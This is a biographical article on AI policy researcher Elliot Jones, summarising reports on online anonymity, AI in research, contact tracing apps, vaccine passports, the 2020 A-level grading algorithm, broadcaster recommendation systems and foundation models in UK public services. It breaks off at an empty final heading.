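# Elliot Jones: AI policy researcher, from Demos and the Ada Lovelace Institute to the UK AI Security Institute

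## Career from Demos to the UK AI Security Institute

Elliot Jones is a British technology policy researcher who has written about how companies and governments test AI systems and how public bodies use them. Jones's most recent known post is research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI. Jones previously worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada), an independent British research institute that studies how data and AI affect people and society, and before that at Demos, a cross-party think tank in London. Eliot Krzysztof Jones of the AI security company Gray Swan AI is a different person.

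Jones's later work often uses the terms "foundation model" and "evaluation". A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, is an AI model that can do many general tasks and on which developers build many applications. Evaluation means any attempt to find out what a model can do, how it behaves or what effects it has. Jones came to both subjects after reports on Twitter, online anonymity and the habits of university researchers. Jones shares credit with colleagues for nearly all the long reports and their findings, and it is usually unclear who drafted which passage.

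### Reports for Demos

At Demos, Jones was a researcher in the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media, the think tank's digital policy unit. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's staff biography as of December 2024, Jones's work at Demos covered the Online Safety Bill (the British legislation on harmful content online), disinformation and advertising transparency. The *Elliot Jones* page on APO, an Australian library of policy reports, lists five Demos reports on rather different subjects: an interim and a final report on AI in research, one on anonymity, one on moral language on Twitter, and *Beyond the bubble*, which urged researchers to take a larger part in online conversation to counter misinformation.

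*Over the character limit*, the Twitter study, came out of a partnership with the Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues at the University of Birmingham. APO's page for Agnes Chauvet also lists it, so Jones had at least one co-author. The university's *Making Wise Choices Online* (2019), written while the study was under way, describes the method as gathering tweets that used the language of virtue, then applying classification algorithms, which sort texts into categories, to learn what else the same people tweeted about. Over 203 days the researchers collected just over a million UK tweets containing "courage", "empathy", "honesty" or "humility". About 71 per cent of them praised or condemned somebody's character. Aidan Thompson, a director at the Jubilee Centre, said users also argued over the words themselves, such as whether people overrate humility.

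The result that drew attention in Demos' *Over the character limit* (2019) came from two statistical models. According to the report's summary, for every ten more tweets with words like "courage" and "empathy", an account would send five more tweets expressing gratitude and one more link to a fundraising campaign. These figures describe an association and don't show that talk of virtue makes people behave better, since someone already inclined to be grateful or charitable may simply use all these words more. The report also found that people who publicly committed to practising a skill under tags such as "#100daysofanimation" kept going for longer if they got more engagement from other users, but people who keep going for longer also have more time to attract engagement. Similarly, the link between the number of tweets about a charitable campaign and the money it raised may exist because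 a popular cause tends to attract both.

In April 2020 Demos published *What's in a Name?*, in which Smith, Jones and Judson (2020) set out to define online anonymity before asking how much of it a democracy should allow. They drew on law, philosophy, history and interviews. They thought the concept rested on three questions: whether anyone can connect a person's actions to that person, how the connection works, and who can make it. They concluded that anonymity is relational, meaning that a person is anonymous only to some other person or organisation. For example, a forum contributor may be unknown to every other contributor but known to the company that runs the forum.

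They used this to set three requirements for any future system. It must protect people's ability to choose anonymity and let accountable security institutions with a democratic mandate use their powers effectively. Other parties may identify an anonymous user only with that user's meaningful consent, which requires more than ticking a box. Smith and his co-authors judged that current arrangements met none of these requirements. Public debate treated anonymity as a cover for trolls and criminals, the internet's infrastructure hindered the security services, and users had no real say over the profiling that funds most online services.

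They proposed a new body to verify identities, at arm's length from both the state and the private sector. It might have a royal charter like the BBC's and be funded by a mixture of public money and user fees. The APO record gives its proposed name as the British Identity Corporation. The system would have to allow three answers to the question of whether someone may connect a user's behaviour to an identity: no; yes, with a warrant or court order; and yes, with the user's consent.

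If a court can order the unmasking of a user, somebody must be able to link that user's name to their behaviour, and a store of such links would attract thieves and less scrupulous governments. Smith and colleagues examined the government's own identity scheme, Verify, alongside Facebook. They concluded that any provider would face serious problems in preventing exploitation and securing sensitive data, but they did not solve these problems. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, supported the project and lent its expertise, and it has a clear interest in the condition about security powers. Smith and colleagues still wanted politicians to defend anonymity publicly as a right of internet users, which suggests that GCHQ did not dictate their conclusions.

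*Research 4.0*, the last of the Demos reports to appear, is the closest in subject to Jones's later work. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, commissioned it. CNI's *JISC-commissioned DEMOS Research 4.0 Interim Report* (2019), a notice to an American network of libraries and universities, dates the interim report to October 2019, the earliest firm date for Jones's work at Demos. Jones, N. Kalantery and Ben Glover wrote the interim report. Jones, Glover and Rob Procter, a professor of social informatics at Warwick University, wrote the final version, which appeared in September 2020.

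*Research 4.0* (Procter, Glover and Jones, 2020) examined how AI was changing academic research in the UK and what it might do over the next fifteen to twenty years. It drew on a literature review and interviews with eleven academics in fields from chemistry to the humanities, a former managing director of an academic publisher and the director of a research council. It also used a forecasting forum, a workshop at the University of Salford and an exercise in which Demos staff imagined possible futures. Procter, Glover and Jones conceded that this evidence base was small. It also leaned towards people who already used AI. The fieldwork finished in 2019, before the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT.

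They found less evidence that AI saved labour than the interim report had led them to look for. AI did bring a "double dividend" of new digital data and new means of analysing it. Historians could have a machine read hundreds of thousands of letters, which would otherwise take decades. But they found little support for the hypothesis that AI would free researchers to spend more time on theory. One interviewee had spent a year cleaning 160,000 letters before any analysis could begin, because the software of the time lacked the necessary nuance. Junior researchers could be trained to do such work, but senior researchers then had to check it. Procter and his co-authors noted that automatic data cleaning was an active field and that the finding might not last.

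Interviewees did not expect AI to take work away from early-career researchers, since it was creating more work in cleaning data, labelling it and building models. They worried that nobody gave proper credit for these tasks. They also described a steady loss of AI talent to industry, partly because of pay and partly because it was hard to come back, as universities hire on publication records that people in companies have little chance to build. Computing facilities varied a great deal between departments and regions, and the arts and humanities seemed to fare worst. Many humanities scholars lacked quantitative skills, while people with technical skills often had too little sense of the ethical risks, such as linked datasets exposing the people in them.

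AI had made little headway outside data analysis. Interviewees thought it could help with literature reviews, mainly by showing researchers what not to read, but several were wary of relying on automatic summaries. Most thought it poorly suited to peer review, in which other academics check papers before publication, because the causes of the backlog were social and cultural. These answers record expert opinion in 2019 and are not a guide to what today's systems can do.

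The futures exercise produced five pictures of British research in 2040:

- In "Decentralised Research", independent researchers have the same tools as universities and large companies.
- In "National Champions", the state shields British technology firms from foreign competitors and takes a share of their successes.
- "Public Service Science" has government missions directing research, with far more public money and public cloud computing, in a country more closed to the rest of the world.
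- In "Big Tech Research", mostly American and Chinese companies dominate the sector and keep much of the work behind closed doors.
- "Backwater Britain" is plain decline, after a failure to invest in technology, infrastructure and skills.

Procter and colleagues presented these as possibilities and did not estimate how likely they were. Their eight recommendations were more practical. They wanted a review of the post-16 curriculum so that every pupil learns basic digital, quantitative and ethical skills, and AI degrees that teach students to anticipate harms. They called for a national audit of research computing and said universities should put less weight on publications when hiring. They also said UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, should consider incentives for using AI, spend more on work across disciplines and pay for "AI industry fellowships" at universities. They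 asked only one thing for junior staff whose work is neglected, which was that funders require each proposal to state clearly that such work would be recognised. That looks weak given the problem they had described, since a promise in a funding bid is easy to forget once the money has arrived.

### The move to Ada

Jones had left Demos by the time *Research 4.0* appeared. Its author note describes Jones as a researcher at Ada who "was a researcher at Demos", and Price (2020) gave the same affiliation on 16 September in *New Report*, a notice on a library news site. An earlier sign of the move is *Can algorithms ever make the grade?*, in which Jones and Safak (2020) discussed that summer's exam results on Ada's website on 18 August. The April report on anonymity thanked "the entire Demos team", which suggests, but does not show, that Jones was still there. A move between April and mid-August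 2020 fits this evidence. It also fits the acknowledgements in *A Room of One's Own*, a sequel to the anonymity report, where Judson and Smith (2020) in October thanked colleagues "past and present", including Jones, for help in getting the work started.

According to Ada's biography, Jones worked on the Online Safety Bill at Demos, which is hard to reconcile with that date. *Abuse and anonymity* (2022), Revealing Reality's study for the culture department, confirms that the government first published the Bill in draft in May 2021. Jones was publishing with Ada that month, as *Checkpoints for vaccine passports* (Jones, Parker and Freeguard, 2021) is dated 10 May.

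The biography may use the later name for a policy that was already under way. The government had set out its plans in the Online Harms White Paper of 2019, which Judson and Smith discussed in the project Jones helped to start. Alternatively, Jones may have returned to Demos for a second spell between the vaccine passport report and the summer of 2022. That might explain why the biography mentions work on online safety law and advertising that does not match the titles of the five reports in APO's list. There is not enough evidence to confirm either explanation.

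### GovAI and the AI Security Institute

In 2022 Jones was a summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and other institutions should handle advanced AI. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) describes a three-month scheme in which people early in their careers each worked on a supervised research project on AI governance. No reliable public source gives the topic of Jones's project or details of Jones's education.

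The Ada Lovelace Institute's biography lists Jones as a senior researcher at the end of 2024, doing "rapid response policy work". By then Jones had led the institute's projects on contact tracing apps, vaccine passports and recommendation systems in public service media. Jones had also studied foundation models in the public sector, and then worked on a 2024 report on how developers and others evaluate these models.

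Jones's profile on the social network Bluesky, which survives in a third-party copy from December 2025, lists the job of research scientist at AISI. This is the only evidence for the move, but it is fairly good. In mid-2026, two pages titled *Elliot Jones* still listed Jones at Ada, one on Lawfare, an American site about law and national security, and the other on the site of AI Standards Hub, a British centre for technical standards. Such pages usually date from the time of a contribution, and nobody has much reason to update them, so they are much weaker evidence than a person's own description. If Ada's biography was up to date in December 2024, Jones changed jobs at some point in the following year.

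The British government founded AISI without legislation in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute's purpose as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the strains in AI governance, treats the change from "safety" to "security" as a shift to a narrower focus on national security that excluded the concerns of civil society. On that account, Jones left an organisation devoted to AI's effects on society for one that had recently dropped part of that subject. AISI may well see its remit differently, and Jones's reasons for moving are not public.

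There is also no first-hand confirmation from AISI of Jones's team or starting date. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) does not name Jones as a contributor, but this proves little, since the list would also leave out a recent arrival or anyone working on something else. Other people's posts that Jones has shared on Bluesky are similarly weak evidence of Jones's opinions or place within AISI.

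## Early work at Ada: pandemic apps, exam grades and media recommendations

Jones's first years at Ada coincided with the pandemic. Most of the work from that time concerned tools that governments had developed in a hurry, namely a contact tracing app, health certificates for entry to public places, and a formula for grading students in place of school exams. A later project examined how broadcasters such as the BBC recommend programmes and articles.

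### The contact tracing app

The British government released the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales on 24 September 2020, four months behind schedule. The app used a system built by Apple and Google, in which each phone broadcast a random code over Bluetooth and changed it every few minutes. Nearby phones stored the codes they received and the signal strength, which showed roughly how far away the other phone was. If a user later tested positive and agreed to share the result, their phone released its recent codes. Every other phone downloaded these codes, compared them with those it had stored, and alerted its owner to any contact that had been close and long enough. Medical Xpress' *Britain finally launches virus app in England and Wales* (2020) gives the threshold as 15 minutes within two metres. Because the phones did the matching, no central database recorded who had met whom.

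The Ada Lovelace Institute credits Jones with *The NHS COVID-19 app: is it an enduring public health technology?*, a post about whether the app would deliver on its promises for 2020 and beyond. Nobody could answer that question at the time. Josh Keith of the Health Foundation (2020), a British health charity, thought automated tracing could prove invaluable. But on launch day he complained that the government had not published the results of its pilots, and asked how the app would protect vulnerable communities that were among the least likely to use it. *Contact-tracing apps*, published by The Conversation that autumn, found very little evidence from other countries on whether such apps made a real difference.

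The evidence since then is mostly favourable. Kendall (2026), one of the researchers who evaluated the app, estimates that it reduced cases over its first three months by about 14 or 25 per cent, depending on the method of analysis. The central estimates for the first year are that it averted a million cases, 44,000 hospital admissions and 10,000 deaths. The chance that an alerted user had the virus never fell below double that of a randomly chosen person, and at the peak in summer 2021 it was 77 times that of a user who had received no alert.

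These are estimates, because nobody can observe the infections that an app prevents. One method compared areas with high and low uptake of the app, and found 1 to 2 per cent fewer cases for each extra percentage point of uptake. People in the high-uptake areas may also have been more cautious in other ways, or better able to stay at home. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they have been measured, and the app's privacy protections limited the data. Kendall also worked with the Oxford group that pressed for digital tracing in March 2020. But the main analyses appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and even the lower figure is substantial for a fairly cheap measure. Those who doubted that the app would help at all were probably wrong.

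Keith's question about vulnerable communities is harder to dismiss, because the reduction in cases varied by place. It came close to 30 per cent only where uptake was high while the virus was widespread. The app could therefore prevent many cases nationally but give little protection in areas where few people had it.

The data are also relevant to the 15-minute threshold. Across 7 million contacts, half of all exposures lasted less than about 40 minutes, while the typical exposure that transmitted the virus lasted six hours. Households made up about 6 per cent of contacts and 40 per cent of transmissions. People usually hear about a positive test at home without an alert, so the app's benefit must have come mainly from contacts outside the home.

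As for "enduring", the app closed on 27 April 2023. The Conversation's *The NHS COVID app is closing down* reports more than 31 million downloads since launch, just over 100,000 of them in 2023. Vaccines had by then become the main way of saving lives, so the closure is weak evidence about how well the technology worked. In 2022, people still reported 30 to 60 per cent of registered positive tests through the app each week.

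### Immunity certificates and vaccine passports

Unlike a tracing app, which gives its user advice, a health certificate gives somebody else, such as an employer or a doorman, grounds to turn the user away. The certificate proposed in 2020 was an "immunity certificate" for people with antibodies from a past infection. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Testing immunity certificates*, Matt Hancock, then Health Secretary, had confirmed that the government was considering the idea. *Something to declare?*, another piece that Ada credits to Jones, raised issues for policymakers to consider while developers were already building the apps.

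The World Health Organisation warned in April 2020 that too little was known about the protection antibodies gave. CDEI (2020), the government's advisory centre on data ethics, noted a worry that young people tired of restrictions might try to catch the virus to earn a certificate. A possible remedy was to offer a shorter-lived certificate to anyone who tested negative. CDEI also expected applicants to need government identification, which marginalised people may not have.

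Better software would not remove these problems. *SecureABC* (2020), which proposes a secure system for antibody certificates, itself calls such certificates "an inherently discriminatory technology". It sets out principles for limiting the risks and concedes that these probably rule out the system's basic use case. It suggests alternatives in which someone still checks the certificates but lets everyone in.

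Vaccines revived the idea in the form of vaccine passports. Israel introduced a "Green Pass" in February 2021 and Denmark a "Coronapas" in April. The British government had earlier called such schemes discriminatory, but that April it announced its own trials. Ada had meanwhile convened an expert panel led by the lawyer Jonathan Montgomery, which reported its findings in *What place should COVID-19 vaccine passports have in society?* (2021). According to SCL's *Roll-out of digital vaccine passport not currently justified says Ada Lovelace Institute* (2021), the panel thought that vaccination status gave no clear evidence of a person's risk to others.

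Jones took up the subject at length in *Checkpoints for vaccine passports*, written with Imogen Parker, an associate director at Ada, and Gavin Freeguard. By May 2021 Jones and colleagues thought it possible that someone could make the case for passports, at home as well as for travel. They set six requirements:

- There must be scientific confidence in the effect on public health. Governments should decide beforehand how far vaccination must reduce transmission, and compare passports with other measures, such as stronger incentives to self-isolate.
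- The purpose must be clear and limited. Passports might be easier to justify for work with vulnerable people, while governments might ban their use for voting or public transport.
- The law must state which uses are legal and give people redress. Those who lose work because of their health status might need employment protection and financial support.
- The design must cover the whole system around the app, from the vaccination centre to the border, with small pilots first and a paper alternative.
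- The public must regard the scheme as legitimate, which requires deliberation with groups such as those who cannot have the vaccine.
- There must be protection against later harms. Laws should have an expiry date, and international agreements should discourage rich countries from hoarding vaccine so that their citizens can go on holiday.

Jones and his co-authors warned against treating a passport as proof of safety. Almost every scheme they examined assessed the individual without considering the local infection rate. Suppose, for example, that vaccination cuts a person's chance of being infectious by 60 per cent. In a town where one unvaccinated person in 50 is infectious, a vaccinated person has a 0.8 per cent chance of being infectious. In a town where the rate is one in 500, an unvaccinated person has a 0.2 per cent chance. Even if every passport were checked correctly, venues in the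 first town would admit vaccinated people who were four times as likely to be infectious as the unvaccinated people turned away in the second.

Negative tests avoid some of these difficulties, but most schemes accepted them for only 24 to 72 hours. Jones and colleagues noted that if accurate home tests became available, a passport based on testing would be more practical, but people could then just show the test at the door instead.

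Supporters of passports could answer that without them, governments would often have restricted everybody, including people who posed little risk. This is a serious argument, and many scientists seem to have accepted something like it. *Why ‘one size fits all’ is not enough when designing COVID-19 immunity certificates* cites a survey of 12,738 scientists in 63 countries, more than half of whom thought certificates would benefit the economy and public health. About 22 per cent were concerned about inequality. A government that waited to meet all six requirements might also not have introduced passports until the emergency was over, and Jones and colleagues admitted that no real scheme had yet had the chance to work through them.

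Some of the requirements would have taken very little time, though, such as publishing criteria for success before launch. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from the App Store* (2023) returned to the subject, covering both contact tracing apps and digital passports. It concluded, according to Biometric Update's *We will never know exactly how effective digital health passes were*, that governments had introduced these tools without a clear idea of what would count as evidence that they worked. Kendall's figures for the NHS app are good evidence of a benefit, but they can't show that the app met a standard if nobody had set one.

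### The 2020 A-level results

The pandemic also led the government to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. Ofqual, the exam regulator, did not want to rely on teachers' grades alone, because some schools would be more generous than others and grades would rise overall. It asked teachers to rank their pupils in each subject, then used the ranking and the school's past results to assign grades.

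Suppose 20 pupils take chemistry at a school where, in recent years, 10 per cent of candidates got an A, 30 per cent a B, 40 per cent a C and 20 per cent a D. The formula gives the first two pupils in this year's ranking an A, the next six a B, the next eight a C and the last four a D. If five of them deserve an A, three will get a B, and nobody can get an A*, the top grade. At a school where 30 per cent usually get an A, the pupil ranked third out of 20 would get one. Ofqual's actual model also used pupils' earlier exam results, which could reduce this effect for an unusually strong year but did not remove it.

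Ofqual made an exception for very small classes and used their teachers' grades, because past results from a handful of pupils are not very informative. This was statistically reasonable, but private schools tend to have smaller classes, and their pupils got better grades.

According to BBC Science Focus' *A level results*, 40 per cent of A-level students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. After protests, the government let students keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's. Jones and Cansu Safak's *Can algorithms ever make the grade?* appeared the next day.

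Jones and Safak thought that standardising grades by formula could have worked in principle, and that there were no good options once the exams were off. They objected mainly to Ofqual's decision to put steady national standards ahead of fairness to individual pupils, which they considered a political choice that deserved public debate beforehand. Jo-Anne Baird, who sat on an Ofqual advisory group, said the regulator was under instructions to control grade inflation and that this was the best possible algorithm within those limits. If so, the fault lay largely with whoever gave the instructions. The Institute for Government's *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco* similarly blamed people and not the algorithm.

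In Ofqual's test on 2019 data, the model gave the right grade about 60 per cent of the time. Jones and Safak called this unacceptably low, but they also reported Ofqual's finding that ordinary marking was about as variable, measured by how often an examiner's marks lead to the grade a senior examiner would give. That makes low accuracy a weaker criticism than it looks. But variable marking can hurt any pupil, whereas the formula was especially hard on strong pupils at schools with weak records, who could do nothing about it.

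Ofqual also had some reason for secrecy. It held back details until teachers had submitted their rankings, presumably to stop them from gaming the model, and kept the exact model private until results day so that everyone would get their results at the same time. A school that knew the formula could have estimated its pupils' grades early, but Jones and Safak wanted schools to have the grades early so that they could appeal in the weeks before publication. As it was, universities were already filling their places while the rules for appeals kept changing, and a successful appeal could correct a pupil's grade without recovering a lost place. Jones and Safak argued that redress means little unless it can reverse the consequences of the mistake.

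Ofqual could still have sought outside criticism in private. The Royal Statistical Society offered independent experts, but Ofqual required them to sign a strict five-year non-disclosure agreement. Jones and Safak thought this was wrong for a system that depended on public trust, and it is hard to see why the secrecy had to last years beyond results day.

### Recommendations at public broadcasters

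The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022) also treats the choice of goal as the main difficulty. It examines the software that public service broadcasters use to suggest what to read, watch or hear next. Jones led the research, and Silvia Milano of the University of Exeter was a co-author, according to the university's *New research identifies how public service media organisations can lead the way*. The researchers interviewed 11 BBC staff who worked on recommendations, representatives of six other European broadcasters, and outside experts. BBC News and the audio service BBC Sounds were case studies.

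A recommendation system that learns from clicks can work against a broadcaster's duties even when its code has no faults. Suppose a news app has room for one story at the top, and eight readers in a hundred click on a story about a celebrity while two in a hundred click on one about the council's budget. A system built to maximise clicks will nearly always lead with the celebrity. Fewer readers then see the budget story, so the system gathers less data about who might have wanted it. Clicks also don't measure any benefit to the town from residents knowing how the council spends their money. *Recommenders with values*, an account from inside the BBC, likewise treats clicks and time spent as inadequate measures of how well the broadcaster serves its purpose.

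The interviewees understood this, and wanted to reach a more diverse audience and be useful to everyone rather than keep people on the product for as long as possible. News teams raised somewhat different concerns from video and audio teams. A practical obstacle was poor metadata (the labels that describe each programme or article), because it is hard for developers to build a varied selection from inconsistently labelled items.

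Broadcasters have a good answer to the criticism of clicks, because programmes can only inform people who watch them. They have been losing audiences to private companies for decades, and their editors have always had to choose what goes on the front page or in the best time slot. Personal recommendations might also help specialised programmes reach the few people who would enjoy them. BBC staff and their counterparts elsewhere very often agreed that audiences wanted and expected personalisation. But the Ada Lovelace Institute found little public evidence for this belief and advised broadcasters not to adopt recommendation systems widely until they had some.

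That was one of nine recommendations. The report also said broadcasters should tell audiences where they use recommendations and let people question them. They should give users more control, perhaps including a choice of algorithm, and involve the wider public in design, since even people who never use a service have a stake in a public institution. Editors and developers should work together from the start. The report called on broadcasters to define what public service means online, standardise their metadata and share evaluation tools, and on UK Research and Innovation to fund a public research hub.

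The BBC was a partner in the project, and the interviews with staff are better evidence of what they were trying to do in 2021 than of what audiences saw. Later research suggests that good intentions were not enough. Iordache et al. (2025) interviewed 16 people about the algorithms at the BBC and the Flemish broadcaster VRT, and describe a continuing effort to balance market pressure with public mission. A report covered by informitv's *Discoverability of public service media* (2025) found that recommendations on iPlayer, the BBC's video service, made viewers much less likely to come across programmes about the arts, international issues or religion unless they already sought out and watched them. The report suggested requiring broadcasters to publish an annual statement of the principles and values behind their algorithms.

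## Foundation models in the public sector

Ada's report on broadcasters came out in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. By February 2023, British government departments were asking whether civil servants could use the chatbot to help write briefings. Jones's main work in 2023 was about the foundation models behind such tools and what public bodies should check before relying on one.

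### Authorship and evidence

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (October 2023) is an evidence review that Jones wrote, with contributions from Renate Samson, Matt Davies, Lara Groves and Andrew Strait. Few of Jones's long reports are so clear about who wrote them. An institute policy briefing with the same title and date condenses the findings for officials. The briefing names no author and lists the institute's policy team as its contact, whereas the review lists Jones. Neither paper mentions an outside client, so the institute probably did the work on its own initiative.

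Jones read academic papers, news reports and government documents, and Ada held two roundtables, one with government teams and one with people from industry, civil society and universities. Jones also drew on meetings hosted by other organisations, including one for London councils. The people thanked in the review include officials from the Department for Work and Pensions and the NHS, and staff of Palantir, Faculty, Accenture and Amazon's cloud business, companies with an interest in selling AI to the state. Jones acknowledged that officials might keep to agreed positions and that outside experts might have preconceptions. The review is therefore good evidence of what insiders were planning and worrying about in mid-2023, but much weaker evidence of whether the tools worked, because nobody tested any for it.

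Ada also commissioned a legal survey from Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters, barristers at Cloisters who run the AI Law Consultancy. They found no British statute that mentioned foundation models. Data protection and equality law still applied, but a regulator that acted without clear authority could face a court challenge for exceeding its powers.

Jones probably also wrote *What is a foundation model?* (2023), an explainer the Ada Lovelace Institute published that July. The page lists no author, but *AI* (2023), a glossary from the Hartree Centre, a British computing centre, attributes to Jones a sentence that appears almost word for word in the explainer. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) also credits its supply-chain diagram to "Jones (2023)". The explainer points out that one flaw in a foundation model can affect every product that other companies build on it. A council that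 buys a chatbot may therefore depend on a company with which it has no contract.

### Proposed and actual uses

Officials and suppliers suggested many uses for foundation models. A model might pick out the key terms of a contract, summarise a case file, answer the public's questions at any hour, or gather what different departments knew about a subject. It might also check a policy draft for errors and bias, or provide counterarguments so that the draft's author could see the gaps. Some proposals were much riskier, such as screening job applicants or helping to decide who should receive welfare.

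One proposal was to have a model invent people in various circumstances and write their correspondence with a public service. Officials could use these invented letters to work out privacy and security problems before sharing real letters. Faculty had already worked with NHS England on synthetic doctors' notes for a similar purpose.

People at the roundtables knew of demonstrations, prototypes and proofs of concept, but of no live system open to large numbers of civil servants or the public. Staff were already using foundation models without permission, however, and one local authority leader learned at an away day that many employees used ChatGPT. David Eaves of University College London called this a "Dropbox moment", after the file-sharing service that office workers adopted before their IT departments did. This evidence is anecdotal, and Jones had no figures for how many people used the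 tools or what they did with them.

The government had issued guidance in June 2023, before Ada's papers appeared. It allowed civil servants to use public chatbots with care, but told them never to enter personal or sensitive information. An official could not, for example, use a chatbot to draft a paper on a change of policy, because that would mean typing in the unannounced policy.

Suppliers told Jones that some public-sector clients saw the technology as "magic" and were afraid of missing out. Jones's main advice was to consider the "counterfactual", meaning what else the organisation could do about the same problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of hiring a person to handle enquiries, or using a simpler AI system, instead of building a chatbot on a foundation model. Officials should judge the options by the Nolan principles, the seven standards for British public life,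 which include openness, accountability and objectivity. The principles are widely accepted but too general to settle most purchases. For example, they don't specify how many wrong answers a council should tolerate in return for a shorter queue.

### Where the risks enter: a council chatbot

Jones took six categories of risk from researchers at DeepMind: discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, users' excessive trust, and wider harms to jobs, equal access and the environment. To see how these arise, suppose a council wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about council tax and benefits.

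A council may make its first mistake before buying anything, by choosing a foundation model when a simpler fix would work. If residents mostly call because one page of the website is confusing, rewriting that page could be cheaper and more reliable than a chatbot. Officials at the roundtables remembered the enthusiasm for blockchain and worried that people would again choose a technology because it was new.

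If the council goes ahead, it will probably buy from a supplier whose product sends each question to another company's model. The council needs to know what both companies do with residents' data and how they have dealt with bias in the model. It also risks lock-in if the chatbot works only with one provider's data formats and cloud service, because switching to a better product later may be too expensive.

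The supplier may then want to train the model further on the council's old correspondence. This could make its answers more relevant, but a model can memorise private details and reveal them to others. Old records may also reflect past unfairness. A chatbot that only searches published pages avoids much of this, although residents will still type personal details into it.

A council chatbot will give some residents a worse service from the day it launches. Models generally performed less well in less widely spoken languages and dialects, which refugees and asylum seekers are more likely to use. In an earlier Ada survey, 19 per cent of respondents had no smartphone, 14 per cent had no internet access and 8 per cent had neither. Closing the council's phone line to pay for the chatbot would do these people a lot of harm, though the chatbot would do them little if the line stayed open.

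Wrong answers are the most obvious danger in daily use. If the chatbot answers 2,000 questions a month and gets 95 per cent right, 100 answers are wrong, and perhaps ten of those tell people they can't have a discount to which they are entitled. Those people are unlikely to apply or complain, because they don't know anything went wrong. Somebody has to check a sample of the answers against the rules, because otherwise the council could receive excellent customer ratings and never find out about the mistakes.

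When the review was written, most models could not look up current information, so a chatbot might also have given people last year's rules. Jones expected access to outside sources to help, and many chatbots now have it, but they can still repeat errors from the council's own website.

People can also trust a fluent chatbot too much. Residents may tell it about debts, illness or family problems, and if the council passed this on to the police or immigration services, other people would have good reason to stay away. Council staff may defer to it too. In *Risk/reward*, an early 2024 article for council leaders, Jones cited the Post Office scandal as an example of an institution trusting an automated system over its frontline workers. That system was not a foundation model, but a council could easily make the same mistake when a caller insists that the chatbot was wrong.

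### Recommendations

Jones thought the government should use its power as a large customer. In his view, public bodies should write ethical standards into tenders and contracts, ask suppliers about risks, and prefer products that would let them change provider later. Some people wanted the state to build its own model, sometimes called "BritGPT", at an estimated cost of £200 million to £1 billion. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that the benefits of a rival to GPT-4 would justify the cost. The briefing favours Eaves's suggestion that public bodies be "fast followers", adopting technology soon after others have shown that it works.

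The most demanding proposal was an independent audit of every foundation model system before the government used it. The Oxford Internet Institute and GovAI, where Jones had been a fellow the year before, had suggested a three-part audit that would examine how the developer manages itself, what the model can and cannot do, and how the finished product affects people and complies with the law. For the council chatbot, many councils could presumably share the audits of the developer and the model, but each would need to know how the product worked with its own rules and residents.

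Jones discussed several objections. There were no accepted standards for auditing these models, and even a good audit could miss risks, partly because qualities such as truthfulness are hard to measure. Audits would also cost money and take time. Jones suggested exempting prototypes and small pilots that had their own risk assessments, and argued that some delay is worthwhile if it prevents harm. This argument is reasonable for a system that decides who gets welfare, but less convincing for a tool that helps a few officials find old memos. The review also does not estimate what audits would cost. Audits before purchase would have missed much of the use happening in 2023, since employees could use free chatbots without any purchase. Training and clear rules for staff were more relevant to that problem.

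Auditors also can't make political choices. Jones gave the example of a new system for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly accuses fewer people overall, but accuses more people from certain groups. An auditor can measure the change, but whether it is acceptable is a political decision. Jones therefore wanted to involve the public through methods such as citizens' assemblies, but admitted it was still unclear how public bodies should do this well. Participation is particularly difficult for a general-purpose model, because people can't easily judge a tool before they know what it will be used for.

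Pilots should begin with simple, low-risk tasks. For instance, a model might suggest a category for each new case, which a specialist could quickly check. A chatbot might direct people to published documents before it advises them about their own circumstances. Larger trials could follow, and councils wanted a shared collection of results to avoid repeating each other's experiments. Public bodies should keep monitoring a system after launch, using real data and complaints. Officials warned that successful pilots sometimes went no further while failed ones gained momentum, so a pilot is only useful if somebody is prepared to act on the result.

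Both papers put some measures more firmly in one place than in another. The briefing lists a requirement to hold data locally among its measures, but its explanation covers only data that cannot legally leave the UK. Jones's review first calls compulsory audits a "possible" mechanism, then lists them among the priorities in its conclusion.

### The case for moving faster

Public bodies had strong reasons to want these tools quickly. Their budgets had fallen in real terms while demand had grown, and suppliers offered advanced models that the state could not build itself. Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, called AI a "silver bullet" in 2024, according to JRF's *Harder, better, faster, stronger*. The government that replaced his that year was at least as keen. Global Government Forum's *UK government issues AI playbook to repair ‘broken public services’* quotes Keir Starmer's promise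 in January 2025 to "mainline AI into the veins" of the country.

A better argument for speed than either slogan is that existing services also fail people. A chatbot that is wrong 5 per cent of the time may be better than a phone line that nobody answers. Staff who already use free chatbots might also be safer with an approved tool that protects residents' data. Jones's own test supports this argument, because a fair comparison has to include the harm the present service does.

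The public seems to accept some public sector uses of foundation models. In focus groups that the UK Government (2023) reported in September, people were most positive about uses that helped the public directly, such as health research. They thought using the models to draft ministerial briefings mostly helped civil servants and ministers, and they wanted safeguards against overreliance. Public sector workers were less worried because they were under pressure and wanted to save time.

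Sceptics doubted that the savings would appear. The Ada Lovelace Institute called the benefits "unproven" in 2023. Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in creative and social computing, went further, telling the House of Lords that efforts to rescue public services with language models would fail, according to Computer Weekly's *Public sector buyers of AI tech must interrogate its suitability*. Models have improved greatly since then, so doubts about their basic abilities now carry less weight. But better models don't fix the records they have to use, and the Institute for Government found old computer systems still holding back progress, including one from 1988 that manages records of about £104 billion in pension payments and a police database from 1974.

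### Government guidance since 2023

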